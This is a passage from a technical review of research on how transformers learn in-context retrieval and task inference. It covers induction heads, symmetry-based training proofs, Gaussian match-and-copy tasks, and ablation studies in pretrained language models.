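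Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that each of these tendencies holds under a mild condition on the attention matrices. The causal mask moves influence towards early tokens as layers accumulate, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards recent ones. The result is often a U-shaped pattern, but not always. In their three-token example, which satisfies the condition, the middle token ends up with 84% of the influence.

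For very deep networks, collapse onto the first token is no longer certain and depends on the sum of λ over all layers. If the sum grows without limit, the first token still ends up with all the influence, as the bottom row of the table suggests. If λ shrinks fast enough from layer to layer for the sum to stay finite, later tokens keep some influence no matter how many layers there are. Residual connections with a constant λ therefore only delay the collapse. The theorem doesn't establish that λ shrinks this way in real models, but real models have a finite number of layers, which may be far too few for collapse.

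Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the theory on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using texts from three collections. They estimated λ for each layer by comparing the size of attention's contribution with the size of the vector it was added to. From these estimates they predicted how much each of 256 input tokens influences the model's next-token prediction, then compared this with the measured sensitivity of the model's prediction to small changes in each token. They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a share of the input's length. The error averaged 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the estimated λ.

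The result is most convincing for the five models that use ALiBi, a form of decay mask. The predictions for these models used only the mask, the decay and the estimated λ, with all content removed from the attention scores. With RoPE, removing the content also removes the information about position, so the predictions for the RoPE models used average attention patterns taken from the models themselves. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, the estimated λ still gave the best prediction in every model, though in some of the ALiBi models it was hardly better than a λ of one half.

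An intervention gives further support. In six models, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted whether the first and last 26 tokens would gain or lose influence. They predicted the direction correctly in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to rule out chance. The changes were generally smaller than predicted.

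Residual connections also matter in the Gaussian task. In Wu and colleagues' attention-only networks, extra depth steadily strengthened the preference for early positions. With residual connections it no longer did, except in the variant with fixed item vectors. In that variant, the network with a decay mask favoured the last position over the first by 6 points at two layers, but favoured the first by about 8 at ten. The effect of depth in a real model therefore can't be inferred from the attention-only theory, and even with residual connections it depends on the items.

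The residual theory explains why some positions in ordinary text influence next-word prediction more than others. Herasimchyk and colleagues did not measure whether a model fails to retrieve facts from the positions with little influence, and they leave that question to future work. Their longest inputs were also far shorter than the 64,000 tokens at which Zhang and colleagues found some of the largest losses.

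## Gaussian tasks with nothing to memorise

In Reddy's task, every class keeps its label throughout training, so a network can solve the task by memorising. This makes the task useful for studying whether a network learns ICL or IWL, but it makes it harder to study how a retrieval circuit forms, because a network may never build one, or may build one and later lose it. Researchers can rule out memorisation by drawing new items and new labels for every sequence. Pairs then practically never repeat, so only retrieval can give the right answer.

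The early associative recall experiments worked this way, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and Gonon and colleagues do the same with random Gaussian vectors. Retrieval circuits form reliably on such data. Random vectors also have no preferred direction, which lets researchers prove things about training that they could otherwise only observe. But the task has no classes, common or rare, and nothing to memorise that could compete with retrieval, so it cannot explain why models switch from memorising to retrieving, or why retrieval sometimes fades.

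### Training confined to 19 dimensions

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* starts from an ordinary two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained 16 of the 32 available tokens, in eight random pairs. After 300 training steps, the researchers calculated from the weights how strongly every token and position attended to every other. Nearly all the structure was in the first layer's attention to the previous position, the second layer's matching of the query, and the copying of the fetched label to the output.

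To explain this pattern, the researchers simplified both the task and the network. For each of the N pairs, they draw an item vector, a label vector and a position vector, each with D components. The item's token holds the item and position vectors, and the label's token holds the label vector and the same position vector with its two halves swapped. This swap, written M, is all that connects a label to its item, and it stays fixed throughout training. The position vectors are new in every sequence, so the network cannot learn to expect the answer in a particular place. The network outputs a vector, and the loss is its squared distance from the right label.

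In the simplified network, each layer appends its output to a token's vector instead of adding it, so that nothing overwrites anything else. The vectors therefore grow from 2D to 4D and then to 8D components. One matrix per layer determines where attention goes, and a third matrix produces the output. Together they contain 28D² weights, or 7,168 when D is 16. The paper proves that 19 numbers describe all of these weights at every moment of training, whatever the values of D and N, under three assumptions:

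- All weights start at zero.
- Each training step uses the average gradient over all possible sequences, not just a sample of them.
- The data are isotropic, which means that rotating all the items and labels together, or all the position vectors together, leaves every sequence as probable as before. Gaussian vectors have this property.

The proof relies on symmetry. Let G be the part of the gradient that affects how the network compares items with items.

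1. Apply the same rotation or reflection E to every item and label. The data are as probable as before, so the average gradient must stay the same.
2. As long as the weights already have the structure in question, transforming the data also turns G into EGEᵀ. So G = EGEᵀ for every E.
3. Let E reverse the sign of one component. This reverses the sign of every entry of G that links this component to another, so all such entries must be 0.
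4. Let E swap two components. This swaps two entries on the diagonal of G, so all the diagonal entries must be equal.

G is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, described by one number instead of D². For position vectors, the argument allows only transformations that preserve the link M, which leaves two numbers, one multiplying the identity and one multiplying M. The parts that compare content with position must be 0, because they would change sign if all position vectors did. Weights of zero have this structure, and every update preserves it. This leaves 3 numbers for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output.

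Real training breaks the symmetry slightly because it uses random starting weights and small samples of data. The simplified network still developed the predicted structure, with some noise, when trained on samples. The theorem limits which weights training can reach but does not determine which of the 19 numbers will grow.

### Three strengths and the order in which they grow

In the experiments, three of the 19 numbers grew much larger than the rest, and together they form an induction head. When the researchers trained only these three and held the others at zero, the loss fell in much the same way, but slightly sooner. The three correspond to the parameters of Reddy's model, which had an induction head built in, whereas this network could have used any of the 19.

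To calculate how long this takes, the paper makes stronger assumptions. Only the three numbers can change, and they change continuously. All the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, which requires D to be at least 2N. No token attends to itself, and the matching pair always comes last. Because the match comes last, only its own label carries a trace of the matching item, which Reddy's formula had assumed.

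Let β1 be the strength of a label's attention to its own item, α the strength of the query's attention to a matching trace, and γ the strength with which the output layer passes on what the second layer has fetched. The loss is then

loss = (1 − γa)² + (2N − 1)γ²b²

where

p = e^β1 / (e^β1 + 2N − 2)

a = e^(αp) / (e^(αp) + 2N − 1)

b = 1 / (e^(αp) + 2N − 1)

Here p is the share of the last label's attention that goes to its item, a is the share of the query's attention that goes to the right label, and b is the share that goes to each of the other tokens. The first term of the loss measures how far the output falls short of the right label, and the second measures how much the other tokens contribute to the output.

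**γ grows first.** With even attention, the second layer fetches the average of the whole context. This average contains the right label, so passing it on is slightly better than outputting nothing. γ grows at a rate of (1 − γ)/N and reaches 1/2 after a time of about 0.7N. With eight pairs, the loss falls only from 1 to 0.94 as γ approaches 1.

**α grows next.** The last label now contains a trace of its item, so attending to that label helps the query. But the trace's strength and the query's attention to the label are each only about 1/(2N), so α grows at a rate of about e^β1/(2N²).

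β1 grows last because sharpening the first layer's attention helps only if the second layer uses the result. β1 therefore grows at α times the rate of α, which makes it roughly α²/2.

The paper proves that, for long enough contexts, γ, α and β1 reach 1/2 in that order. γ takes time proportional to N, while α and β1 take time proportional to N². The paper defines the emergence of ICL as when all three have reached 1/2, but the network can hardly retrieve anything then. With eight pairs, when α and β1 are at 1/2, the right label gets 6.6% of the query's attention, compared with 6.25% when attention is even.

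The same equations also show when retrieval starts to work. Substituting α²/2 for β1 gives

dα/dt ≈ e^(α²/2) / (2N²)

α grows faster as it gets larger, and in a long context it rises sharply at a time of about √(2π)N², or 2.5N². The time of the jump in performance therefore also grows quadratically with the context length. The researchers measured quadratic growth too, though with a threshold of 0.1 for α and β1. Their network was restricted to the three numbers and trained on perpendicular vectors, so the measurement tests the mathematics but not whether the assumptions suit an ordinary transformer.

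### Why the time grows as N² here and as N in one layer

Nguyen and Reddy found that their one-layer network takes a time of about 2.5N to learn retrieval when its attention parameter starts at zero. This resembles 2.5N² because their learning equations have the same form as the two for α and β1, with N in place of N². The time units differ, so only the growth with N can be compared.

Most of the difference comes from the task. Nguyen and Reddy put each item and its label in the same token, so uniform attention dilutes the useful signal only once, when the query averages over the context. With separate tokens, attention must first bring each item into its label's token from among the earlier tokens, which dilutes the signal a second time. Extra depth alone does not have this effect, since Nguyen and Reddy also measured linear growth in a two-layer transformer.

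The loss function also matters. Squared error keeps γ close to 1 while attention is even, because a larger output would overshoot. Cross-entropy sets no such limit, so in Reddy's formula the corresponding parameter ξ keeps growing during the slow phase, and a larger ξ makes α grow faster. If contexts are long and there are many more possible labels than pairs, applying the same approximations to that formula gives a time proportional to N^1.5. Neither paper makes or tests this estimate, but it suggests that the exponent of 2 is partly due to squared error.

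| Setting | Time until retrieval works |
|---|---|
| Item and label in one token, one layer, cross-entropy | proportional to N |
| Item and label in separate tokens, two layers, squared error | proportional to N² |
| Reddy's formula: separate tokens, two layers, cross-entropy | roughly proportional to N^1.5 (estimate) |

Reddy also argued that the slow phase prepares the network to retrieve. The early growth of γ has a similar role, but it takes up only a small part of the wait, because γ levels off after a time proportional to N and the loss then stays almost flat for much longer.

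When every context contained every label, most runs of Reddy's minimal model went in the wrong direction. This cannot happen in the task with new vectors, because there is no fixed list of labels that a context could contain in full, and a negative γ immediately increases the squared error. The induction head forms without the other 16 numbers, but this does not contradict Reddy, because γ is one of the three that remain.

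### Bringing memorisation back into the proof

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the symmetry argument to data that a network can partly memorise. Each common token has a regular partner but sometimes appears with a different one. Rare tokens receive a new vector in every sequence, so the network cannot memorise them. The common pairs are interchangeable, and this symmetry replaces the rotational symmetry used in the earlier argument. As a result, in a two-layer network with one head per layer, the attention and output weights stay within 28 dimensions. Of the four that matter most, three form an induction head and the fourth recalls a token's regular partner from the weights.

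In their experiments, the network learned to recall regular partners first. They prove that, once it has done so, the average gradient on the induction head shrinks to a fraction

r + (1 − r)v

of its previous size, where r is the share of queries that are rare tokens and v is the share of common queries whose partner is not the regular one. This is simply the share of queries that memory cannot answer. If 10% of queries are rare and 5% of the common ones have an unusual partner, the fraction is 14.5%, so the induction head develops about seven times more slowly from then on.

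Memorisation can prevent retrieval in Nguyen and Reddy's task, but it only delays retrieval in Musat and colleagues' data, where some queries always require it.

Musat and colleagues also studied burstiness and proved that, in a long context, the gradient on the induction head is proportional to the number of times the relevant pair occurs. This agrees with experiments by Chan and colleagues and by Reddy. It may also explain why the time to develop an induction head for Markov chains grows more slowly than N². With ten states, the current state has occurred about N/10 times, so the number of useful matches grows with the context and offsets some of the dilution. This explanation goes beyond what Musat and colleagues proved, because their theorem assumes a fixed number of matches.

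Their proof keeps the token vectors and what each head copies fixed, so the network learns only where to attend and how to produce the output. It also shows that weights that start inside the 28 dimensions stay there, but it doesn't show that weights that start elsewhere move towards those dimensions, although they did in the experiments.

With a third layer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of two attention strengths and found sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 prevailed only when a strength belonging to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 also started high. They suggest that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppresses the one in layers 1 and 3, which allows the one in layers 1 and 2 to develop. The training curves seem to fit this explanation but do not establish it.

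### A match that only a comparison can find

Gonon and colleagues wanted a task on which ordinary transformers would develop an induction head every time. Removing memorisation is not enough for this, because a network may still find the match by some easier route. Their task, Gaussian Match-and-Copy, has no separate items and labels. A sequence consists of T random vectors e1, …, eT and a query, which they generate as follows:

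1. Draw each vector from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D per component.
2. Choose a hidden position t at random from 1 to T − 1.
3. Make the query a weakened copy of et plus noise. In the experiments, the correlation between the two is 1/c², where c is 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3, which gives 0.83, 0.69 or 0.59.
4. Make the target the *next* vector, et+1, multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a little noise.

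The network has to learn the fixed matrix, but knowing it does not help to find the match. Each feature of the design closes off a shortcut:

| Shortcut | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Remembering which vector follows which | All vectors are new and independent |
| Learning a fixed set of possible matches | There is no fixed set |
| Spotting a match that looks unusual | The match has the same distribution as the other vectors |
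| Learning where the match tends to be | The position is random |

Marion and colleagues had studied a similar Gaussian task that allowed one of these shortcuts, because the matching vector had a shifted mean. In Gaussian Match-and-Copy, the matching vector differs from the others only in its correlation with the query.

### What transformers learn from it

Gonon and colleagues trained small transformers with the GPT-2 and Llama 3 designs and gave every attention head three scores. The first is the head's average attention to the previous token, the second is the query's attention to the token after the hidden match, and the third comes from the repeated-sequence test for induction heads that Olsson and colleagues used. With eight vectors and attention spread evenly, these scores start at about 0.34, 0.13 and 0.09.

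In a two-layer network, all three stayed near their starting values while the loss was flat. Between training steps 120 and 200, the loss dropped and the highest scores rose to nearly 1. The heads with high previous-token scores were in the first layer, and those with high induction scores were in the second.

The pattern held across a wide range of settings, including depths of 2 to 32 layers and sequences of up to 1,024 vectors with up to 1,024 components each. Longer sequences and weaker correlations delayed the drop in loss and made it more gradual. Some training settings failed altogether, but whenever a network solved the task, its scores rose as the loss fell. Networks with one layer never solved it. This failure is useful evidence because the scores only describe where heads attend, not whether the network depends on them. A typical run of 1,000 steps took about a minute on a single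 consumer graphics card.

To test whether the circuit works only on Gaussian vectors, Gonon and colleagues froze a trained network's attention and MLP layers and replaced its input and output layers. They then trained only the new layers on the Omniglot task of Singh and colleagues (2024), with two images and two labels per context. The network reached 99% accuracy on characters it had not seen in training. A network trained from scratch needed three times as much computation to reach 90%, and did not reach 99% in the time allowed.

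The frozen layers can therefore retrieve labels for data unlike their training data. However, the query was an exact copy of one of the two images, so the network did not have to match different drawings of the same character. The experiment also lacked a comparison with layers frozen at random weights, which would show how much the new input and output layers contribute by themselves.

### Networks without attention

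Gonon and colleagues compared the transformers with four attention-free networks of similar size and compute: a GRU (a recurrent network), S4 and H3 (state-space models, which carry a running summary of the sequence), and Hyena (which uses long convolutions). All of them received one of the easiest versions of the task, with eight vectors of 16 components and a correlation of 0.83.

The noise in the target sets a minimum error of 0.01, and always answering with zeros gives an error of about 1. Both transformers came close to the minimum within 2,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, S4 had levelled off near 0.05, H3 and Hyena above 0.1, and the GRU between 0.2 and 0.4. Making the attention-free networks deeper or wider did not bring their error down to the transformers' level.

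These networks had learned a good deal, since their errors were far below 1, but they retrieved less accurately. Lack of space probably doesn't explain this, because the whole context contains only 128 numbers and each layer of these networks is at least 192 units wide. The designers of H3 and Hyena intended them to do well on associative recall, so good results on one recall task evidently do not guarantee good results on a closely related one. This matters when researchers use such tasks to predict the quality of language models. The comparison does not cover attention-free networks in general, because it did not include Mamba, a later state-space model with a selection mechanism that Musat and colleagues describe as inspired by induction heads.

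### How attention turns into a hard choice

Larger weights reduce the attention that softmax leaves on the wrong positions, but many different weight matrices can achieve this. Gonon and colleagues asked which of them gradient descent approaches.

A simplified version of the task has no noise, so the query is an exact copy of eₜ and the target is exactly eₜ₊₁. The network has a perfect previous-token head, and what the induction head copies is fixed. Training changes only one matrix W, which gives position s the score eₛᵀW·query. The *margin* of a wrong position s is the score of the right position minus the score of s. When all the margins are large, the wrong positions together receive little attention.

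The *max-margin solution* is the smallest matrix that gives every wrong position in every training sequence a margin of at least 1. A matrix's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Gonon and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, W keeps growing while its direction approaches that of the max-margin solution. The way the network compares vectors depends on the direction of W, so it settles, while the growing size makes the network favour the best match more and more strongly.

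The margin grows slowly. With a single margin m, the attention on wrong positions is about e^−m, and the squared error is proportional to e^−2m. Its gradient shrinks at the same rate, so dm/dt is proportional to e^−2m and m grows like half the logarithm of training time. Training 100 times as long therefore reduces the attention on wrong positions about tenfold. Cross-entropy on the attention weights would reduce it about a hundredfold, because that loss is proportional to e^−m.

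The theorem requires three kinds of conditions:

- **The data have a suitable geometry.** Some matrix must give every wrong position a positive margin, and the comparisons that determine the max-margin solution must be linearly independent. The target must not be a weighted average of the other candidates, or the network could reproduce it by blending them without attending to the target at all. Finally, the differences between the target and the wrong candidates must all point in broadly the same direction. The researchers show that random Gaussian vectors very probably meet these conditions if they have enough components for the number and length of the training sequences.
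- **Training succeeds.** The loss must approach zero, and the squared sizes of the gradients must have a finite sum.
- **The last stage of training is stable.** The hardest comparisons must come to dominate the gradient, their relative weights must settle, and most of the interactions between them must not push W away from the max-margin direction.

The researchers assume the second and third kinds of condition without proving them. They checked all the conditions in one run, with eight training sequences of four vectors each, and its behaviour was consistent with them. In that run, W aligned closely with the max-margin solution and grew at the predicted rate. In other settings, the cosine of the angle between W and the max-margin solution generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 before training stopped. Gonon and colleagues could not tell whether those runs were still converging or had settled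 on another direction. The theorem also assumes that the previous-token head has already formed, so it describes how retrieval sharpens but does not explain the sudden drop in loss.

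## Tasks that copying a label cannot solve

In the retrieval tasks described so far, the context contained the answer, but language models can often answer correctly when it doesn't. For example, after "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", a model can complete "Peru:" with "Lima", which is not in the prompt. An induction head only copies tokens from the context, so if in-context learning (ICL) consisted entirely of copying, accuracy on such prompts would be zero.

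Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, measured this gap on six text-classification datasets. They gave language models eight labelled examples and counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked the right label first out of its whole vocabulary. Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, got 73% right when at least one example had the query's label and 14.5% when none did. Four larger models got between 22% and 49% right without the label. The scores without the label may understate what the models can infer, because three of the datasets have only two labels. In those datasets, leaving out the right label means all eight examples have the wrong one, so any copying favours the wrong answer.

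Cho and colleagues also disabled a set of attention heads that rarely coincided with the induction heads. Llama 3.2-1B's accuracy without the label fell from 14.5% to 1.1%, compared with 10.7% when they disabled the same number of random heads. They believe these heads remove information from the query's representation that is irrelevant to the task. But this explanation does not cover the capitals example. When they trained filters to remove information in this way, none improved predictions of capitals. They reason that there is nothing to discard because every country has a different capital.

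### Sixteen attributes and one implied question

If the examples pair people with their occupations, a model should answer the query "Geoffrey Hinton" with "researcher", not a nationality. Zhao and Inoue (2025), in *Beyond the Induction Circuit*, built an artificial version of this problem. Each item is a vector of 256 components that encodes 16 attributes, with 16 components for each. An attribute's components are one of 16 random centres plus Gaussian noise, and the choice of centre is the attribute's value. Only one attribute matters in each sequence. The network receives four items, each labelled with its value for that attribute, and must predict the query's value.

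Zhao and Inoue divided the attributes into four groups and gave each group a shared set of 16 labels, 64 in total, so that a label alone would not reveal which attribute counts. A label narrows the choice to four attributes, and the network has to find the one that fits the examples. One example is enough (15/16)³, or 82%, of the time, because each of the other three attributes has a 1 in 16 chance of fitting it by coincidence. Two examples are enough 99% of the time.

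A one-layer network with a single attention head levelled off below 40% accuracy, far above the 6% expected from guessing within the right group of labels. Giving it up to 12 examples helped little. Adding either a second layer or eight heads alone made almost no difference, but a network with both improved suddenly during training and ended above 50% accuracy.

These scores alone do not rule out copying. The right label appears in the context by chance in 1 − (15/16)⁴, or 23%, of sequences. A network that copied the right label whenever it was present, and otherwise guessed among the group's remaining labels, would score about 29%. Zhao and Inoue kept the sequences that contain the right label because a network might otherwise learn to avoid every label in the context, but they did not report accuracy separately for sequences without it.

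A test with new centres gives better evidence. The one-layer network did little better than guessing on it, whereas a network that could match and copy should still have correctly answered many of the sequences that contained the right label. The one-layer network was therefore probably not copying. With new centres, failure is also unavoidable for values that appear in none of the examples, because their labels are arbitrary and can only be learned in training. The network uses the context to infer which attribute counts and its weights to recall the label, combining ICL with in-weights learning (IWL).

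Zhao and Inoue propose two operations. In "label space identification", the network restricts its answer to the group of labels that the examples come from. A network trained with all items blanked out could still do this. In "generalized induction", the query attends mainly to the labels in the context, as in an induction head, even when none of them is the answer. The two-layer, eight-head network showed this pattern after its sudden improvement, whereas the query had previously attended mainly to the items.

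This is preliminary evidence from a short conference paper. The attention patterns come from individual sequences, and Zhao and Inoue did not disable parts of a trained network to see whether its answers depended on them. They do not explain how attention to wrong labels leads to the correct label, and they leave tests on language models to future work.

### Choosing between three label tables

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) traced how a network learns to infer a task. They used Reddy's Gaussian items and two-layer network but replaced the fixed assignment of labels to classes with three random ones. Each assignment gives each of 64 classes one of 32 labels. All four examples in a sequence follow the same assignment, and the network must give the query's label under it. They did not add the query's class to the context, so there was usually no matching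 pair to copy from.

With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps:

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | query attends to itself | query attends to itself |
| 2 | about 75% | query attends to the labels | query attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | each label attends to its item | query attends to the labels |

In phase 1, the network has memorised the three possible labels for each class and guesses among them. In phase 2, it also uses the labels in the context but ignores which items they belong to. In phase 3, it uses complete pairs of items and labels, which identify the table.

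Minegishi and colleagues tested whether these attention patterns limit accuracy by training networks that each had only the connections for one phase. The networks with phase 1 or phase 2 connections each levelled off at the accuracy of their phase, and the one with phase 3 connections rose to 100% in a single step. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers controlled which patterns were available.

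It is less obvious how labels can help without their items. Minegishi and colleagues worked this out for a simpler case with two tables, in which every class has its own label and no class has the same label in both tables. Suppose the query's label is 5 in the first table and 9 in the second. If 5 appears in the context, it belongs to some other class, so the first table can't be in use and the answer must be 9. With four examples and K classes, the wrong candidate appears with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. This gives

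accuracy = 1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

or 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the phase 2 connections matched these values almost exactly. Here the presence of a label counts *against* it, which is the opposite of copying.

With 64 classes the formula gives only 53%, so it does not explain the 75% in the main experiment. In that experiment, however, classes share labels and the tables are random, so some labels are more common in one table than in another. The network could probably use these differences to recognise the table from the labels alone.

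Phase 2 may explain a puzzling result from Min and colleagues, who found that giving language models examples with random labels lowers their accuracy only slightly. When Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels within each context, their network's accuracy on the shuffled sequences rose as phase 2 began. A circuit that ignores which label goes with which item would tolerate shuffling, but Minegishi and colleagues did not look for such a circuit in a language model.

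The intermediate phases depend on the set-up. With 128 or more classes, the network skipped phase 2, and with 16 or more examples, it reached 100% accuracy in a single phase. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly because one head kept to the phase 1 pattern while the other developed the phase 3 pattern. The attention of the head that developed the phase 3 pattern still changed abruptly, so a smooth learning curve in a language model does not rule out sudden changes inside it.

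The researchers checked one pretrained model, the 48-layer GPT2-XL, on 872 film-review prompts, each with two labelled reviews and a query. They averaged attention over all the heads in each layer. Labels attended most to their own reviews in early layers, and the query attended most to the labels in middle or later layers. Phase 3 has the same order, but an induction circuit that copies a label would also produce it. The only possible labels were "positive" and "negative", so the right one was often in the prompt. The check therefore doesn't show that GPT2-XL infers tasks this way.

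### Resuming an interrupted sequence

In both of these tasks, the network can look up the answer in its weights once it knows the task. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, removed this possibility as well. Their data come from linear dynamical systems. Each system has a state, a vector with five components, and a random orthogonal matrix U that turns each state into the next:

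x_{i+1} = U x_i

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Six consecutive states are enough to work out the matrix U, after which every later state is predictable.

Each training sequence switches back and forth between systems. An opening symbol shows which system comes next, and the pairing of symbols with systems changes from sequence to sequence. In the main test, a 12-layer transformer receives ten states from each of several new systems, then the opening symbol of the first system, and must continue that system from where it stopped. The next state has not appeared before, so the network has to recall the system and apply its U.

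The symbol identifies the system, so predicting the second state should be no harder than predicting the first. But the network learned to predict them at different times. With five systems in the context, its error on the first state barely changed for about 25 million training sequences and then dropped sharply. Its error on later states had begun to fall much earlier.

Daniels and colleagues explain this by a second source of information. Once the first resumed state is visible, the network can identify the system by checking which one would have produced that state, without using the symbol. They tested this by changing the test sequences in several ways:

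- When the symbol pointed to the wrong system, the error on the first state rose at the stage of training where it would normally have fallen. The errors on later states hardly changed.
- When all the systems passed through the same state at the moment of resumption, that state no longer identified the system. With two systems in the context, the error on the second state stayed near 1, about as bad as always predicting zero, compared with about 0.01 normally. The symbol still identified the system, but the network did not make good use of it.
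- When the symbol was new, the network at first ignored it and continued the old system accurately. After about 30 million training sequences, it began to treat the continuation partly as a new system.

The last result shows that later predictions still depend somewhat on the symbol. The network mainly uses the symbol to resume a system and the observed states to continue it, but neither strategy explains all of its behaviour.

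The researchers used edge pruning to test whether the two predictions use different parts of the network. This method removes as many connections as possible while keeping the error on one prediction low.

| Connections kept | Error on first state | Error on second state |
|---|---|---|
| all 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200, chosen for the first state | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40, chosen for the second state | 0.32 | 0.02 |

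The two sets had no connections in common, and each did badly at the other's prediction. This supports the case for two mechanisms, but the evidence for complete separation is limited because the researchers pruned a network from an earlier training run, used a single arrangement of five systems, and did not hold out data for evaluation. Both pruned networks were also about five times less accurate than the full one on their own prediction, so the full network may use connections that pruning removed.

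They then looked for the same difference in timing in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The prompts contained two Spanish sentences with English translations, marked only "X:" and "Y:", and a third sentence to translate. Accuracy on the first word-piece of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second was higher and improved more gradually. With the labels "Spanish:" and "English:" instead, the gap between the two accuracies disappeared. Before the jump, the model could already start a translation, but it could not infer from the examples that translation was the task.

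This resembles the small network's behaviour, but it does not show that OLMo uses two separate circuits. The first piece of an English translation also reveals much of the task, which makes the second piece easier to predict.

### Where the induction head stops

A model can copy a label from an example that shares no words with the query. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that labelled sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". They found heads that look for examples of the same class as the query, such as other complaints when the query is a complaint, and copy their labels. These heads work much like induction heads. When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", only about half of the models' preference for the right label followed the examples. The rest followed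 the meaning of the words and came from outside this circuit.

When the label is missing, part of the induction circuit remains useful because the network still has to gather information from the examples. In phase 3 of Minegishi and colleagues' network, each label's position first takes in information about its item, as it would with a previous-token head. The query then uses the pairs to identify a table instead of copying a label from one of them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) proposes a similar extension for sums in which every example answer is one too high. In that hypothesis, previous-token heads work with "function induction" heads, which pass on the operation of adding one, whereas an induction head would pass on a token.

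Task inference failed on new centres in Zhao and Inoue's network because the examples did not determine the missing labels. Daniels and colleagues' network could continue new systems because the observed states determined U. Even when the context contains enough information, choosing a familiar task and learning a new one may require different mechanisms. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the rolls of biased dice. Three dice produced 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare dice produced the rest. Networks trained with few rare dice treated a new die as a mixture of familiar ones, while those trained with many estimated its odds from its rolls.

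Yan and colleagues then removed selected directions from the networks' internal vectors. Removing the directions that represented the three common dice eliminated the benefit of context for these dice but only 12% of the benefit for new ones. Removing a different small set of directions eliminated 96% of the benefit for new dice and only 4% for the common ones. They found a similar geometry in 12 pretrained language models but did not test whether those models' answers depend on it.

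## Checks of the toy findings in real language models

Most of the networks described so far were not trained on natural text, and the checks on pretrained models were usually brief additions to the main experiments. Other researchers have started from language models and tested whether the models' answers depend on induction heads, whether these heads account for learning from examples, whether training data have the same effects as in small networks, and whether recall scores predict a model's quality.

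### Induction heads in pretrained models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. In language models of every size with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, and most of this advantage appeared in the same period. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the advantage appeared at that time instead. They proposed that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models, partly by matching tokens that are similar but not identical.

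The strength of the evidence for this proposal varied by model. In small networks without MLPs, disabling the heads gave strong causal evidence that they produced most of the ICL. In small networks with MLPs, there was strong evidence that the heads contributed to ICL, but only moderate evidence that they produced most of it. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on correlations, and they warned that another change during the same period could be responsible.

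*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablations in eight small open models. In each, the best induction head gave at least 87% of its attention to the right token on a repeated random sequence, compared with about 1% for a random head. Disabling this head hurt copying significantly more than disabling random heads in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may have made up for the loss, as they did in the network Singh and colleagues studied. Disabling the MLP in the same layer hurt copying at least as much as disabling the head, so copying in these models does not depend on attention alone.

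In 2025, Park and colleagues prompted large language models with random walks on a graph, written as sequences of tokens. The models learned from this context to continue the walks with valid steps, and as they did, the arrangement of their internal vectors came to resemble the graph. This suggested that a model first builds a map of the graph and then uses it to choose the next step.

A 2026 conference paper, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Consecutive tokens in a walk are always neighbours on the graph, so a model that copies whatever followed the current token last time always makes a valid step. Disabling the attention heads that make up the induction circuits substantially reduced performance. The map may be a by-product of the previous-token heads, which mix each token's vector with that of a neighbour. When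 the researchers mixed random vectors this way just once, a two-dimensional plot of the result resembled the graph.

Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for large models, though the evidence here comes from a task that copying can solve completely. The result is also a reason not to infer that a model uses an orderly arrangement of internal vectors just because the arrangement exists.

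Language models can still copy poorly, however. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on a random sequence of 1,024 tokens followed by its repetition. An ordinary model predicted the repetition worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, even though the sequence was within the context length used in training. Models with a built-in copying component developed fewer induction heads, which fits the view that ordinary models form these heads because copying helps them predict text.

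### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Most people who use the term ICL mean *few-shot learning*, in which a model does a task after seeing a few examples, rather than the late-token advantage. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the two measures depend on different attention heads.

They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, which Todd and colleagues had described in 2024. The output of these heads represents the task itself, such as translating into French, and adding it to a model's internal vectors can make the model do the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt scored each head in three steps:

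1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Give the model prompts for the same task with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer show what to do.
3. Replace the head's output with the average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

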